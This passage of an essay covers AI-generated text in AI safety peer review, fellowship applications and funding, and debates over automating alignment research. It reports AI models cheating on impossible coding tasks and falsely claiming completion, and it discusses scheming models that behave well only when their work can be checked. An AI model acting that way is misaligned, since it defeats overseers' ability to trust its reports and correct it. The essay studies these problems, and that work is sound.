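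Twenty-four papers is also a small sample. If the gap typically varied by two points from paper to paper, the true average gap could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.2. Even so, with three reviews per paper, one AI-written review that is 1.38 points too generous would raise the paper's average score by almost half a point. If 17% of reviews are AI-written and spread at random, 43% of papers would get at least one.

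The chairs suggest publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after review, as ICLR already does. They had asked people whose abstracts had high AI scores for permission to print them as examples, and nearly all refused. Perhaps publicity would deter some of these people, though few would want to appear as a bad example even if they had written their abstract themselves.

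### Fellowships and funders

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, when MATS (2026) first reviewed applications centrally. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and helped score the rest. Mentors ranked those who reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers.

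MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. It flagged about half the answers on technical governance, a third or more of those on empirical research, and roughly a tenth of the writing samples. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer to one widely answered question was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human-written.

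If MATS had rejected everyone flagged on that question, it would have lost about 22 of the 172 people that mentors ranked. MATS can't tell whether its graders marked applicants down for AI text or whether those applicants were weaker anyway.

For winter 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a form allows it, and warns that those who do may be disqualified. Although MATS has graded applications with AI, it wants to learn what the applicant can do, and a chatbot's answer doesn't show that. The ban makes it more harmful to wrongly flag an application as AI-written, particularly for people who only used AI to correct their English.

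A small group of funders supports much of the early-stage work. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announces that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, is closing and that the Transformative AI Fund is starting with a seed grant of about $1 million. The new fund takes applications at any time. Most of the old fund's remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how far to trust each evaluator. Lightcone Commons expects to give away $15–25 million in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the same method, with just three recommenders for one track that has a budget of $2–4 million.

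These evaluators often know the applicants or can call them, so a polished application counts for less than it would with a large public funder. One grantmaker prefers applications written by people because a grant's success depends on the applicant as well as the idea, and it can be hard to tell whether AI supplied only the wording or also the reasoning.

Relying on reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they don't have one yet. A reader commenting on EA Funds' announcement predicted that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if funders admit it. An open application process helps newcomers only if someone takes unknown applicants seriously, and AI-written applications leave reviewers less time to do that.

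### Claims that nobody can test yet

Some safety research is no harder to check than other computer science. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- In some work, the main test is whether a number improved. An example is reducing how often a chatbot flatters its users.
- "Normal science" relies on experiments or mathematics. Researchers might train a model on insecure code, for instance, and study how its behaviour changes.
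- For conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Whether a given set of tests would be enough to show that a future system is safe is largely a question of this kind.

People have been good at settling disputes in the first two kinds of research but poor at it in the third, where philosophers and forecasters can disagree for decades. Alignment research includes all three. A commenter on *an alignment journal coming soon* argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would consider very speculative philosophy, while conceding that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge.

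Reviewers are also scarce. The Alignment journal's organisers describe a young field that draws on machine learning, decision theory, game theory and philosophy, with few settled methods and no large database of experienced reviewers. An expert in one of these subjects may not notice a basic mistake in another.

Even a good experiment gives only indirect evidence on the most important question, which is whether an AI system will cause harm once released. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system just to find out. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. A reviewer can check that the authors ran the test correctly, but must judge how much it reveals about a more capable system.

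### Letting AI do alignment research

If AI speeds up AI development while safety research continues at human speed, safety will fall behind. This is Carlsmith's main reason for wanting to automate alignment research. People would still need a way to tell whether the results were good.

The most encouraging results come from tasks with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a second model compared the description with the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark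 the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method was the highest scorer among roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence, because the agents couldn't optimise for it.

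Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about tasks without such a score. They assume that the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging the research, but argue that its mistakes could still be harder to find than a person's. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. Reviewers also won't think to look for some mistakes, because a person would be unlikely to make them. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own.

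AI models already cheat often on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said 29% of the time that it had finished. People can still catch many such failures fairly easily. Catching them will be harder when the task is to write a convincing argument, because an unsound argument that persuades the reviewer gets the same reward as a sound one.

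Individually correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, fifty times higher. AI agents built on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who reads one paper at a time won't notice the overlap.

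Other fields usually correct such mistakes eventually, when someone builds on the result and it doesn't work. In alignment, a mistake might go unnoticed until a company has released a dangerous system.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can evaluate the researcher as well as the research. If an AI does well on problems that people can check, and keeps doing well as those problems get harder, there is some reason to trust it on slightly harder problems that they can't check. This approach depends on ruling out scheming, because a scheming AI could behave well when people can check its work and badly when they can't.

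Carlsmith also suggests using AI to improve evaluation methods. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether those people can find them with AI help. This would apply the medical journals' planted-error experiment to arguments. It would measure whether AI help works, which the field now mostly guesses at, though planted mistakes may be easier to find than those a capable AI makes by itself.

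The two sides differ mainly on how much of the work depends on judgement. Carlsmith thinks much useful alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and that doing more of it will help people evaluate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even routine testing involves judgement, such as deciding which behaviours to look for. Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith where good benchmarks exist, but they don't settle the dispute, because the team deliberately chose problems that a benchmark could score.

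### Newcomers, position papers and separate venues

Strict rules save reviewers' time partly by keeping people out. In *a letter to the editor*, a new LessWrong member describes looking through rejected posts while trying to learn the site's customs, and being surprised at how many the moderators had rejected as suspected AI text. A first-time author may simply leave, while an established researcher can ask the moderators for an exception, as Nanda in effect did, and will probably get a reply.

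In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that computer science position papers must first pass peer review elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has objected to the rule. It is a particularly poor fit for AI safety, where a warning about a future system often has to be an argument because there is nothing to experiment on yet. If review takes six months, the warning may come after the system's release.

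The rule also applies regardless of who wrote the paper or whether it is sound, so it delays a careful argument written by a person but lets a machine-written paper with a weak experiment go straight to the moderators. Authors can still post arguments on LessWrong, but researchers and officials outside the field may be less likely to find them there or take them seriously. But arXiv's moderators aren't supposed to act as peer reviewers, and they would struggle to tell a good argument from one that is merely well written. An exception for safety papers would be easy to abuse, since anyone can call a paper a safety paper.

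After the workshop chairs published their figures, one reader proposed separate venues for AI-assisted safety research, where authors could share such work openly without adding to the load at the main venues. A separate venue could also require the agent's full logs and every experiment it ran, which most workshops don't. That would expose much of the selective reporting that a finished paper hides. AI-written papers have already had their own conference, Agents4Science.

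However, a separate venue would need expert reviewers from the same small pool. It would probably also carry less prestige, so an author who wanted a conference paper on a CV would have a reason to hide the AI's role and submit to the main venue. A separate venue would work best for people who want feedback on their results more than a publication. And as AI use becomes normal, a venue for "AI-assisted" work may cover nearly everything.

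The Alignment journal's organisers take the opposite approach. They plan to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, hold them responsible for what they submit, and pay expert reviewers. Their provisional scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page and doubles the pay for an excellent review, with extra for speed. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, which tells readers far more than acceptance alone. Reviewers may also get an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own first opinion.

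The organisers expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. That seems reasonable for work that may influence whether a company releases a powerful system, and it is little compared with the $50,000–200,000 they estimate a typical American paper costs to produce. But reviewing all 801 of the workshop's submissions at that rate would cost $2.4 million, more than twice the Transformative AI Fund's seed grant. If the journal received that many submissions, it would have to reject most of them before paying anyone to read them, and its editors would have to rely on the same unreliable signals as everyone else.
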